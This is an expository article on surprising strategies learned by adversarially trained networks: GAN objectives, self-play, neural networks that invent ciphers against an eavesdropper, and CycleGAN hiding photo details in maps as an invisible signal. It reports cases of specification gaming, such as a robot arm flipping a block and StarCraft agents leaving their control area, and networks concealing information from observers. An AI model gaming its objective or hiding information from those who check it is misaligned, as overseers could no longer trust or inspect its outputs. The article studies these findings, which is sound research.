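# Unexpected strategies found by adversarially trained neural networks

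## Training networks against each other: the basic setups

Adversarial training, in the broad sense, trains a neural network against another learner with an opposing objective, or against attacks computed during training. The adversary may be a network that eavesdrops on messages, a network that separates real images from generated ones, a rival player in a game, or a search for inputs that the first network gets wrong. People who work on image classifiers often use the term more narrowly, for training a classifier on attacked inputs. An adversary lets researchers train a network for a goal they can't specify directly. Nobody has a formula for a convincing photograph of a face, but a second network can learn to detect unconvincing ones, and the first can train until the second no longer succeeds. This setup doesn't specify how the first network should reach its goal, and researchers have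 repeatedly found that networks did so in ways they had not planned.

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers (such as the pixels of an image) into another, using a large number of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts with random parameters and a loss, a formula that scores the network's output, where lower is better. The gradient of the loss, computed with calculus, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. Gradient descent uses a small batch of examples (a minibatch) to move all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The researcher's intentions affect the result only if they are built into the loss, the data or the network's architecture.

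### Opposed objectives as a minimax problem

With two networks, the loss of each depends on the parameters of both. The simplest arrangement is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so that a single value function $V$ describes the whole contest. Call the networks $G$ and $D$, and let $V$ be the payoff to $D$. Then $D$ trains to raise $V$, $G$ trains to lower it, and the problem reads

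$$\min_G \max_D V(D, G).$$

For each possible $G$, the inner maximum in the formula gives $D$'s best response, the strategy that does best against that $G$. The outer minimum then gives the $G$ that loses least against $D$'s best response. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither side can improve by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to someone who always plays rock is paper, but the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds.

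### The GAN objective and its ideal equilibrium

The best-known problem of this form comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator $G$, which turns random noise $z$ into a sample $G(z)$ such as an image, and a discriminator $D$, which takes a sample $x$ and outputs the probability that $x$ came from the real data. The objective is

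$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, taken over real samples in the left-hand term and over noise in the right-hand term. The left-hand term is large when $D$ gives real samples a high probability of being real, and the right-hand term is large when $D$ gives generated samples a low one. Only the right-hand term involves $G$, so the generator never receives a real image as input and learns about the data only through the discriminator's gradient.

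What is the best discriminator against a fixed generator? Write $p_g$ for the distribution of the generator's samples. At each point $x$ the discriminator contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))$ to the value, and an unrestricted $D$ can take any value at one point without affecting the others. An expression of the form $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$ peaks at $y = a/(a+b)$, which gives

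$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}.$$

Where real images are three times as dense as generated ones, the right answer is 3/4. Putting $D^*$ back into the objective leaves a quantity that depends on the generator alone:

$$C(G) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g).$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The minimum, $-\log 4$ or about $-1.39$, therefore occurs only at $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$. At the ideal equilibrium, the generator should reproduce the data distribution exactly, with every kind of image in the right proportion, and the discriminator should output 1/2 for every input.

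This result determines the distribution $p_g$, but many mappings from noise to images yield the same $p_g$, and the objective scores them equally. Goodfellow and colleagues also proved convergence only under strong conditions: the generator and discriminator have unlimited capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and the updates act on $p_g$ itself. Real training adjusts the parameters of finite networks instead. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs, the convergence results do not apply there because they depend on convexity. The 2014 paper acknowledged the lack of guarantees but defended using ordinary networks on the grounds that they perform well in practice.

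### Alternating updates, self-play and frozen opponents

Solving the inner maximisation completely before every generator step would take too much computation and would make the discriminator overfit on a finite dataset. Goodfellow and colleagues instead alternated $k$ discriminator steps with one generator step, and used $k = 1$. This keeps the discriminator near its optimum as long as the generator changes slowly. They warned that if the generator trains too far ahead of the discriminator, it may map many noise inputs to the same output.

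They also changed the generator's loss. Early in training, the discriminator confidently rejects generated samples, and $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ becomes nearly flat. When $D(G(z)) = 0.01$, its slope with respect to the discriminator's raw score (the number before it is converted to a probability) has size 0.01, while the slope of $\log D(G(z))$ is 0.99. Training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ therefore gives much stronger gradients at this stage and keeps the same fixed point, but the game is no longer strictly zero-sum.

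How often to update each network relative to the others is a matter of judgement. In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, Abadi and Andersen (2016) trained two networks to exchange messages that a third, the eavesdropper, could not read. They trained the eavesdropper on two minibatches for every one they used for the pair, aiming to give it a slight edge without overfitting it to the pair's current code.

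Because the two networks are trained in alternation, each candidate $G$ faces whatever $D$ exists at that step, rather than the best possible $D$ assumed in the minimax formula. Each learner's target keeps changing, and the usual update doesn't account for how the other side will react. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising results in machine learning, describes an exception. The algorithm LOLA includes a model of the opponent's next learning step in each agent's update. Its developers tried it on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game of partly opposed interests in which a player gains by betraying the other in any single round, but both do worse if they betray each other than if they cooperate. Agents that trained independently kept betraying each other. To the researchers' surprise, the LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, cooperating until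 the other side betrayed them.

Game-playing systems mostly learn by reinforcement learning. An agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, such as +1 for a win, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. In self-play, the opponent is a current or past copy of the same agent, so it grows stronger as the agent does, and no human games are needed. David Silver of DeepMind, in an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, describes the process as a long accumulation of "micro discoveries", in which the system tries variations, keeps what works against its present form, and repeats this millions of times. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that, over 40 days of training, found the standard corner sequences that human players had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of previously unknown sequences that top players now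 study and use. However, self-play doesn't test the agent against strategies that never turn up among its own copies.

In a third arrangement, the researcher freezes the parameters of one network and trains another against it. Because the frozen network no longer changes, this is ordinary training again, and it tends towards a best response to that one network. This is a natural way to test a network that has finished training. Once Abadi and Andersen had stopped training the communicating pair, they trained many new eavesdroppers to break the finished code. An adversary trained from scratch in this way is called a fresh adversary, and it can find weaknesses that the original adversary missed while its opponent was still changing.

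Freezing also leaves networks open to exploitation even if they were never meant to be opponents. In a 2018 experiment, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained a small controller entirely inside the imitation. The controller learned to move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing and put out fireballs that were starting to form, which can't be done in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber attributed this to the controller reaching states far from the imitation's training data, where the imitation's predictions are wrong.

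### Three meanings of "unexpected"

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, define surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and note that this describes the experimenter's state of mind. They also warn that hindsight bias makes a trick look predictable once someone has explained it. Surprise alone is therefore a poor way to sort cases. Sorting them by how the solution relates to the task is more helpful, and it distinguishes three quite different situations.

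Sometimes a network finds the kind of solution its designers intended, but in a form nobody chose. The standard example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. Players learn to make this type of move on the third or fourth line, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and it was a winning move. The form of a solution is often left open because many solutions are equally good. Abadi and Andersen point out that if their networks encrypt by combining each bit of the message with a bit of the secret key, any reordering of the key works equally well, provided sender and receiver use the same one.

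A loophole lets a network satisfy the literal specification of its objective without achieving the intended outcome. Exploiting one is called specification gaming or reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the block over instead. This can happen without an adversary, but adversarial setups have loopholes too. For example, an image translator met its objective by hiding one picture inside another.

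Krakovna and colleagues treat the training environment, as well as the reward, as part of the specification. Dharna and colleagues also distinguish flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment, though they grant that the boundary is fuzzy, and they found both kinds in a set of small StarCraft II battles. In some runs, the flaw was in the reward. Agents earned reward for damaging enemy shields, some of which regenerate, so they learned to let the shields recover and then hit them again. In other runs, which had no extra rewards for intermediate progress, the reward was reasonable but the environment was flawed. The agents walked out of the area in which the simulator gave them control, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought competently for them.

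Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block and Move 37 at two ends of one spectrum, and concede that they have no objective way to tell a loophole from a welcome invention. Both solutions score well on the stated objective, but they differ in whether that objective captured what people wanted. In Go it did, because people wanted the program to win, even by a strange move.

In the remaining situation, which can arise only with an adversary, a network learns a defence that works against the adversary it trained with but against few others. Abadi and Andersen give a hypothetical example from an early stage of their own setup, in which the sender and receiver settle on rot13, a trivial cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places. The current eavesdropper cannot read it, but could after a little more training. If training stopped before then, the loss would look excellent. The objective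 need not be at fault, since it calls for a code that defeats the best possible eavesdropper. The weakness comes from using the current eavesdropper as a stand-in for the best one. Changing the reward would not fix this, but testing the code against a new adversary would reveal it.

### What a collection of surprises can show

Dharna and colleagues published a collection of accounts of such behaviour in August 2026 because, they say, much of the record had passed by word of mouth. It is a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, which covered only evolutionary algorithms. It holds 26 accounts representing the work of over 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented, told first-hand by the scientists involved, and ten come from published papers, interviews and posts. A newly documented account can still describe an earlier finding. The sixteen include the account of the image translator,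 for instance, whose hidden signal Chu and colleagues had described in 2017.

The organisers publicly asked for any story in which an AI system had surprised its creators, especially if the behaviour could be seen as unsafe, and wrote directly to researchers who they thought might have one. From the responses and the public record, they kept mainly behaviour that emerged while researchers were pursuing some other goal. They mostly left out staged demonstrations set up to test whether a model will deceive or coerce, with one acknowledged exception, a safety evaluation of GPT-4. This selection makes the accounts better evidence of what happens unprompted.

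It also means that the collection can't show how often such behaviour occurs. Calculating a rate would require the total number of comparable training runs, including those in which nothing odd happened, and nobody collected those. Every account was included because something surprising occurred. Selection can be heavy. For the earlier collection, Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and called the result a "greatest hits" selection. It is also unclear whether the published accounts make such behaviour seem more or less common than it is. Curators favour striking stories, which would exaggerate its frequency, but Lehman and colleagues also observe that researchers usually treat these episodes as nuisances, fix the bug and never publish, which would hide many cases.

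The 26 cases from Dharna and colleagues support the claim that unexpected behaviour has appeared in many subfields of modern AI and under many training methods. One well-documented case in each subfield is enough to support this. Calling such behaviour "commonplace", as they do, is a stronger claim. To measure how often it occurs, someone would have to run one setup many times and count the runs in which it appears.

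## Three networks that learned to encrypt messages

Abadi and Andersen trained their sender and receiver against the eavesdropper twenty times, without teaching any of the networks a cipher. Ten runs met their standard for success, but none of the twenty produced a cipher as good as the simplest unbreakable one. A 2018 follow-up explains much of this gap. The eavesdropper's task was so hard that a weak cipher was enough to defeat it.

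### Who sees what, and what each network trains for

Cryptographers traditionally call the sender Alice, the receiver Bob and the eavesdropper Eve, and Abadi and Andersen gave these names to their three networks. Alice receives a message (the plaintext $P$) and a secret key $K$, both strings of $N$ random bits, and outputs $N$ numbers, the ciphertext $C$. Bob receives $C$ and $K$, Eve receives only $C$, and each outputs a reconstruction of $P$. Each message comes with a new key. Eve can't alter messages or insert new ones. The ciphertext doesn't have to look random, as long as Eve can't recover the message from it.

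The best solution is for Alice to XOR each message bit with its own key bit. XOR outputs 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they agree. Bob can recover the message by XORing the ciphertext with the same key, because the two operations cancel out. If the key bits are random, secret and never reused, this scheme is the one-time pad, and no amount of computing power can break it. A ciphertext bit of 1 is as likely to come from a message bit of 0 as from a 1, so Eve can only guess.

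Write $e_B$ and $e_E$ for the number of bits that Bob and Eve get wrong in a message. Eve trains to minimise the average of $e_E$. The obvious objective for Alice and Bob would be to minimise $e_B - e_E$, which rewards them for every bit that Eve gets wrong. But if Eve were wrong on every bit, its output would contain the whole message, and Eve could read it at the next training step by flipping all its answers. An eavesdropper with no information gets half the bits right by chance. Abadi and Andersen therefore trained Alice and Bob to minimise the average of

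$$e_B + \frac{(N/2 - e_E)^2}{(N/2)^2}.$$

The right-hand term is zero when Eve gets exactly half the bits wrong and rises to 1 when Eve gets all or none of them wrong.

All three networks start with a fully connected layer, in which every output can depend on every input. Four convolutional layers follow, each sliding a small window along the row of numbers and applying the same function at every position. The fully connected layer can place any message bit next to any key bit, and the convolutions can then combine neighbours. Abadi and Andersen wanted a design that could learn XOR but didn't favour it. They also gave Alice and Bob separate parameters, so that decryption could differ from encryption.

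### Twenty runs and the retrained eavesdroppers

In one successful run with 16-bit messages, Eve trained on two minibatches for every one used to train Alice and Bob. Both Bob and Eve started with high errors. Bob's error then fell, but Eve's gradually fell too, because the early code was partly readable without the key. Around step 10,000, Alice and Bob changed their code in a way that reversed Eve's progress. By about step 15,000, Bob was making almost no errors and Eve was close to guessing, and the remaining steps raised Eve's error only slightly. Abadi and Andersen compare these dynamics to evolution. Somewhat random changes seem to mix key and message bits a little, and gradient descent then quickly increases the mixing.

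Six of the twenty runs failed during training, either because Bob's error never fell below 0.05 bits or because Eve's never rose above 7.3 bits, where random guessing gives 8. Abadi and Andersen tested each of the other fourteen against five new Eves, trained for up to 250,000 steps each, and recorded the best result. The best Eve for each run got between 4.67 and 6.97 bits wrong, with a mean of 6.1. The researchers counted a run as a success if Bob's error was at most 0.05 bits and the best new Eve got at least 6 bits wrong, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. Ten of the twenty runs succeeded. With minibatches of 512 messages instead of 4,096, the success rate fell from a half to a third. Messages of 32 and 64 bits gave similar results, with success somewhat more frequent at 64.

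The threshold is lenient, because an Eve that gets 6 of 16 bits wrong still gets 10 right, two more than chance. All fourteen pairs had kept their original Eve above 7.3 errors, but the best fresh Eve for each pair made at most 7. Every cipher therefore leaked information that the original Eve had missed. The loss function is partly responsible. For a 16-bit message, its squared penalty is 1/64 when Eve gets 7 bits wrong and 1/16 when she gets 6 wrong, so training does little to stop a small leak. Abadi and Andersen chose this penalty because an Eve that guesses will sometimes get a few extra bits right, and they got no satisfactory results with a linear one. They acknowledge that the squared penalty usually lets Eve do slightly better than chance.

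*Neural Cryptography*, a student project at MIT by Modesitt, Henry and colleagues, repeated the experiment and found that giving Eve more training often let it recover a significant number of bits. In one example, an Eve trained for 50 extra epochs learned to decrypt nearly 70% of the plaintext, close to the worst result among Abadi and Andersen's fourteen. Only about one trial in six withstood this longer attack. The students also had more trouble getting the networks to converge, and had to train Alice and Bob together a little before introducing Eve. A course project is modest evidence, but its finding is consistent with the original results.

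Abadi and Andersen didn't work out the cipher that any of their runs produced, but they did study one successful run. Changing the key changes the ciphertext, so Alice uses the key. The cipher isn't simply XOR, because many ciphertext values lie between those that stand for 0 and 1. Flipping one key bit substantially changes three to six of the 16 ciphertext values and slightly changes others, whereas in a one-time pad it would change exactly one. Flipping a message bit has a similarly spread-out effect.

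Modesitt and colleagues thought the networks had learned obfuscation rather than encryption, because the ciphertexts often seemed to be little more than a mapping onto arbitrary values between −1 and 1. Meraouche, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Learning multi-party adversarial encryption and its application to secret sharing*, report that a group led by Zhou ran standard statistical tests of randomness on ciphertexts from this setup, and that the ciphertexts failed several. These failures don't by themselves prove that the message leaks, because Abadi and Andersen never trained the networks to produce random-looking output. The retrained Eves are more direct evidence of a leak, since they recovered message bits.

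### Hiding one value, and public keys

Often, only some information needs to be encrypted. For example, a company might want to publish a prediction about a customer without revealing one of the attributes behind it. Abadi and Andersen built an artificial version of this problem with four correlated numbers, $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$, where $C$ now stands for a sensitive value rather than the ciphertext. Alice receives $A$, $B$ and $C$, and outputs a public estimate of $D$ and a ciphertext. Bob uses both outputs and the key to make a better estimate of $D$. Eve sees both outputs but not the key, and tries to recover $C$. Alice and Bob train to reduce the squared error of both estimates of $D$ and the covariance between Eve's guess and the true $C$ (a measure of how far the two rise and fall together). The training did not specify which information to encrypt or which to leave out of the public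 estimate.

To measure leakage, the researchers compared Eve with Blind Eve, a network whose only information about $C$ was its distribution. Early in training, Eve's error was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than Blind Eve's. This advantage then shrank to zero, while the public estimate stayed only slightly less accurate than Bob's. However, the comparison can miss some leaks. If the outputs revealed how far $C$ was from its average but not in which direction, Eve's best guess would still be the average, so neither its error nor the covariance would show the leak. The result also comes only from the Eve that trained alongside Alice and Bob, and a newly trained Eve might recover more. In later work on removing personal attributes from text representations, newly trained classifiers recovered attributes that the original adversary no longer could.

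*LCGuard* (2026) applies the same basic design to AI agents that share internal data with each other instead of text. It trains a function and a decoder against each other. The function transforms the shared data while keeping them useful for the task, and the decoder tries to reconstruct sensitive inputs from the transformed data. The decoder gets several updates for each update of the function, to keep the adversary strong.

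Abadi and Andersen also tried public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it. They added a network that turned Bob's secret key into a public key, and gave the public key to both Alice and Eve. This is much harder than the shared-key problem because Eve has the same key as Alice, so secrecy can only come from a computation that is easy to do and hard to reverse.

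Most of these runs failed. Often, Alice and Bob appeared to communicate secretly until the researchers reset and retrained Eve, which then decrypted the messages nearly as well as Bob. One run withstood five retrained Eves, but after Alice and Bob had trained further, Eve could decrypt their messages. Abadi and Andersen think Alice and Bob had most likely happened to find an obscure code rather than a secure one, because their networks couldn't learn general versions of the modular arithmetic behind modern public-key ciphers. However, the researchers couldn't rule out that the networks had found matrix operations that are hard to invert.

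### A network that can be read as a formula

Testing against more Eves was the main way to learn how secure the original networks' ciphers were. In *Learning Perfectly Secure Cryptography to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography* (2018), Coutinho, de Oliveira Albuquerque and colleagues built CryptoNet, a network small enough to read. They designed it so that it could learn the one-time pad but didn't have to.

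Their design had to get around a difficulty with XOR. Gradient descent needs functions that change smoothly, and XOR jumps between 0 and 1. Coutinho and colleagues replaced bits with angles, using 0 for the bit 0 and $\pi$ (half a turn) for the bit 1. XOR then becomes addition. Adding 0 and $\pi$ gives $\pi$, which stands for 1. Adding $\pi$ and $\pi$ gives a full turn, which is the same direction as 0. The formulas for converting a bit $b$ to an angle $a$, and back again, are

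$$a = \arccos(1-2b), \qquad b = \frac{1-\cos a}{2}.$$

Both formulas also accept values between 0 and 1, so the network can change gradually during training.

CryptoNet converts the message and key bits to angles, takes weighted sums of the angles and converts the sums back. If all the weights are whole numbers, each output is the XOR of the inputs with odd weights, because an even weight adds only full turns. The researchers could therefore round the weights of a trained network and write its cipher as a formula. Alice and Bob shared one CryptoNet, so applying the network twice with the same key had to return the original message.

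Without an adversary, the network had no reason to use the key. In one 8-bit run, it turned the message $p_0, p_1, \ldots, p_7$ into

$$p_1,\; p_0,\; p_6,\; p_3,\; p_4,\; p_5,\; p_2,\; p_7.$$

This scheme swaps two pairs of bits and leaves the rest unchanged. Applying it again restores the message, so Bob makes no errors, but anyone else who knows which bits are swapped can read it too.

The researchers then added an Eve that, as in the original experiment, tried to reconstruct the message from the ciphertext. One of the 8-bit ciphers from this training was

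$$\begin{aligned}
&p_0 \oplus k_3,\quad p_3 \oplus k_0,\quad p_2 \oplus k_0 \oplus k_3 \oplus k_4 \oplus k_5 \oplus k_6 \oplus k_7,\quad p_1 \oplus k_0,\\
&p_4 \oplus k_1,\quad p_5 \oplus k_2,\quad p_6 \oplus k_2,\quad p_7 \oplus k_1,
\end{aligned}$$

where $\oplus$ means XOR and $k_0$ to $k_7$ are the key bits. The cipher uses the key, but it masks both $p_1$ and $p_3$ with $k_0$. Anyone who XORs those two ciphertext values cancels out $k_0$ and obtains $p_1 \oplus p_3$, which shows whether the two message bits are equal. The pairs $p_4, p_7$ and $p_5, p_6$ leak in the same way. Coutinho and colleagues compare some of the learned ciphers to the Vigenère cipher, an old and breakable scheme that repeats a short key along the message.

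Eve could not benefit from these leaks. If the ciphertext reveals that two random bits are equal but not what they are, Eve can guess the same value for both. It will get both right half the time and both wrong otherwise, which averages one correct bit out of two, the same as with no information. No eavesdropper, however powerful, could do better at this task against this cipher. Training a new Eve wouldn't have revealed the weakness either, unless the researchers had also changed its task.

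### Why an easier task for Eve gives a stronger cipher

Coutinho and colleagues changed Eve's task, borrowing from the chosen-plaintext attack, a standard cryptographic attack in which the attacker can pick messages and see them encrypted. Eve receives two plaintexts and one ciphertext, and only has to identify which plaintext Alice encrypted. The researchers describe Eve as choosing the plaintexts, but the network only does the classification, and it receives random pairs during training.

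This task is far easier for Eve than reconstructing a message, and the leaky 8-bit cipher offers little protection against it. Its ciphertext reveals three equations that Alice's plaintext always satisfies. A random alternative satisfies all three only one time in eight, so Eve can identify the right plaintext with certainty in 7/8 of cases and guess in the rest, which makes it right 15 times out of 16. The original Eve did no better than chance against the same cipher.

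Alice and Bob could defeat the original Eve just by making each message bit unpredictable on its own, which many flawed ciphers do as well as the one-time pad. The new Eve had an easier task, so to defeat it they had to remove every relation between message and ciphertext that it could detect. The table shows the number of runs in which the network learned a one-time pad.

| Adversary during training | 4-bit key | 8-bit key | 16-bit key |
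|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Eve reconstructs the message | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Eve identifies which of two plaintexts Alice encrypted | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In the one-time pads that the researchers print, each message bit has its own key bit, in a scrambled order such as $p_0 \oplus k_5$, $p_1 \oplus k_7$, $p_2 \oplus k_1$. Communication was also more reliable against the new Eve. At 16 bits, Bob learned to decrypt without errors in all 20 runs, compared with 11 of 20 against the original Eve. Coutinho and colleagues suggest that the original, weaker Eve leaves many solutions open, which may create more places for training to get stuck.

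The new task doesn't fully explain the success, because the researchers also strengthened Eve in other ways. They trained the original type of Eve on ten minibatches for every five used to train Alice and Bob, and the new type on 60 for every three. They also built the new Eve from the same XOR-like operations as CryptoNet, and enlarged it until it was good at breaking the kinds of cipher that CryptoNet tended to learn. They conclude that the new task isn't enough without a very strong adversary, and that designing one for larger networks is a hard open problem.

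Modesitt and colleagues tried a similar change with the original architecture and had no successes in 100 trials. Their Eve received a plaintext and a possible ciphertext, judged whether they belonged together, and reached nearly 100% accuracy. This result is hard to interpret because Eve may have recognised the format of the ciphertexts rather than a leak. Alice's outputs were continuous numbers, while the false ciphertexts seem to have looked more like plain bits. Adding noise to the false ciphertexts to blur this difference barely reduced Eve's accuracy. Either way, a strict adversary can reject bad ciphers but can't ensure that training finds a good one.

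The students then built networks that combined each message bit only with the key bit in the same position. These learned XOR or its negation in only about one run in twelve. More often they learned a simpler function such as OR, which outputs 1 if either bit is 1. The output of OR equals the message bit when the key bit is 0, but it is always 1 when the key bit is 1, so Bob has to guess. Overall, Bob is right 75% of the time, and Eve's accuracy was near 60%. Training often got stuck at this compromise.

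According to Meraouche and colleagues, a group led by Li obtained the one-time pad in a different way, using redesigned networks and three attackers. One attacker received only the ciphertext, and another received the ciphertext and the key. The third received a plaintext and two candidate ciphertexts, one real and one random, and had to pick the real one. Meraouche and colleagues judged this method more likely to produce a one-time pad than Coutinho and colleagues' method, and used it to train four networks to communicate.

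### How much resistance to a neural eavesdropper proves

Coutinho and colleagues wrote that being secure against another neural network "means nothing in terms of real security". Cryptographers call a cipher secure only if it resists every attacker within stated limits of computing power, and a trained Eve is just one attacker. Abadi and Andersen accept that their approach gives much weaker guarantees.

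The history of the field supports the objection. Coutinho and colleagues describe a scheme from 2002 in which two networks agreed on a secret key by gradually synchronising with each other. Its inventors showed that an attacker with an identical network and the same learning procedure was extremely unlikely to synchronise with the two networks. Adi Shamir and colleagues broke the scheme in three different ways that same year. Human analysts also broke other ciphers built on neural networks.

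Neural networks are also poor codebreakers when they have only examples to learn from. In *Limitations of the Use of Neural Networks in Black Box Cryptanalysis*, Bellini, Hambitzer and colleagues (2022) examined why, and noted that no neural network had yet learned to fully imitate even two rounds of AES-128, a standard cipher that uses ten. Two rounds are far too few for security, so a network's failure to break Alice and Bob's code is weak evidence that the code is strong.

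Networks do better when people give them a method of attack. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NeuralCPA*, use them in the standard chosen-plaintext game, in which the attacker can ask for encryptions of messages it chooses. The attacker submits two plaintexts, receives the encryption of one and has to tell which it was. It adds a fixed difference to each plaintext and asks for the encryptions of both altered versions. A trained network compares each of these with the original ciphertext and scores how likely the two are to come from messages with that difference. The attacker picks the plaintext with the higher score. The researchers tested this method on ciphers with fewer rounds than the full versions. Calderon, Johansson and Günlü (2026), in *Evaluating PQC KEMs, Combiners, and Cascade Encryption via Adaptive IND-CPA Testing*, also turn the two-plaintext game into a classification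 task, to test empirically encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. A network that wins the game has found a leak, but a loss doesn't show that the encryption is secure, because the network may be a weak attacker.

The security of the one-time pads that CryptoNet learned doesn't depend on Eve. The researchers could read the formula, and a mathematical proof shows that it is secure if every message gets a new random key. In the standard chosen-plaintext game, the key stays the same while the attacker requests encryptions. A one-time pad fails immediately under these conditions, because XORing any known message with its ciphertext reveals the key. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) notes that practical ciphers should at least keep their key secret from such an attacker. Coutinho and colleagues leave open whether a network can learn to protect a long message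 with a short key, as practical ciphers do, and advise against using neural encryption in real systems.

In *Accelerating Training and Enhancing Security Through Message Size Optimization in Symmetric Cryptography*, Abhisar, Yadav and Mishra (2024) extended the three-network setup to messages of up to 1,024 bits, and a review by Razek (2026) covers it among recent AI-based encryption methods. Using longer messages doesn't resolve the objection, because a neural Eve is no better a test of long ciphers than of short ones.

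Other recent work starts from established ciphers instead of training networks to invent new ones. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, study how to build cryptographic functions, such as decrypting an input, into a neural network. This creates risks because standard ciphers expect bits, while neural networks also accept the values in between. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, found an attack on this approach and a way to block it by forcing inputs into the range from 0 to 1. They leave open whether the whole construction can be guaranteed secure given the limited numerical precision of real computers.

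## An image translator that hid one picture inside another

The networks that learned to encrypt did so because their loss rewarded secrecy. CycleGAN, which converts images from one style to another, had no such term in its loss, but its two generators learned to pass each other information in a signal too faint for people to see. When it turned aerial photographs into maps, it stored details of each photograph in the map.

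### Translating images without matched pairs

Earlier image translators learned from matched pairs of images showing the same scene in both styles. Such pairs are often expensive to collect, and for some tasks they don't exist, since no photograph of a zebra has a counterpart showing the same animal as a horse. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which learns from two separate collections of images with no information about which ones correspond.

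CycleGAN trains four networks together. To translate between aerial photographs and maps, it uses a generator $F$ that turns photographs into maps and a generator $G$ that turns maps into photographs. As in any GAN, each generator is paired with a discriminator, which learns to tell the generator's output from real maps or photographs.

The discriminators alone leave too much open. $F$ could satisfy its discriminator with a flawless map of some other town, because the discriminator never learns which photograph the map came from. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a cycle consistency loss, a penalty for failing to recover the original image after translating it to the other style and back. They compare this to translating a sentence from English into French and back again. For photographs $x$ and maps $y$, the loss is

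$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_x \|G(F(x)) - x\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_y \|F(G(y)) - y\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences between pixel values. The generators train to lower this loss, with a weight of 10, along with their ordinary GAN losses.

Zhu and colleagues also translated street photographs into label maps, in which each colour stands for a kind of object, such as road or car. Adding the extra term to the GAN losses raised accuracy, averaged over the kinds of object, from 11% to 22%. A system trained on matched pairs reached 40%.

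### Why a map can't hold a photograph

The cycle loss assumes that $F$ and $G$ can be exact inverses, with one map for each photograph and one photograph for each map. But many different photographs can match the same map. A map shows a building as a plain grey block whether its roof is red or white, and the same map fits photographs with trees in different places.

If $F$ drew only what a real map shows, $G$ could not reliably reproduce the roof colours and the trees, and the loss for photographs would stay well above zero however long $G$ trained. The map has to carry those details for the loss to get close to zero, but the discriminator penalises a map that shows them openly. A very faint pattern meets both requirements. The objective doesn't specify where in the map the information should be, or require that people be able to see it.

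In the original paper, Zhu and colleagues reported that the reconstructed images were often close to the originals even for maps and aerial photographs, where one side contains far more varied information, but they didn't explain how this was possible. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, explained it as steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. They called the strategy "not as surprising as it seems at first glance", because there was no perfect one-to-one correspondence for the networks to learn.

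### How the researchers found the signal

Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN for 500 epochs (passes through the data) on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then gave it new photographs. One showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map was solid grey there, but the reconstructed photograph had the dots in the right places. The researchers saw the same effect with nearly every photograph they tried, and in CycleGANs trained on other kinds of image.

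To look for the source of the dots, the researchers increased the contrast within each small area of the map. This revealed a fine texture in parts that had looked empty. A real map processed in the same way did not have this texture.

They then added random noise $z$ to the generated map and measured how much the reconstruction changed:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\,\|G(F(x) + z) - G(F(x))\|_1.$$

Averaged over 50 photographs, $V$ came close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256. That is three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, too little for a person to notice. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some image data to save space, also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels did much less damage. The researchers concluded that most of the information about the photograph was in small, rapid variations from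 pixel to pixel, and little was in the visible features of the map.

In another test of how the code worked, Chu and colleagues edited a tree onto a grass field in a photograph, put it in a different place in a separate copy, and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, the reconstruction contained both trees and no unexpected artefacts. The changes seem small enough for $G$ to respond to each almost independently. However, the code had no fixed symbol for a tree. Adding the same change to the map of a different place did not always produce a tree, and sometimes produced artefacts.

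### A generator that became easier to steer

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network produce a chosen output. Chu and colleagues found that $G$ was highly vulnerable to such inputs. They picked a target photograph $x^*$ and an unrelated map $y$, then used gradient descent to adjust the map's pixels until $\|G(y) - x^*\|$ was small. They could make $G$ output the target from virtually any map, with changes to the map too faint to see.

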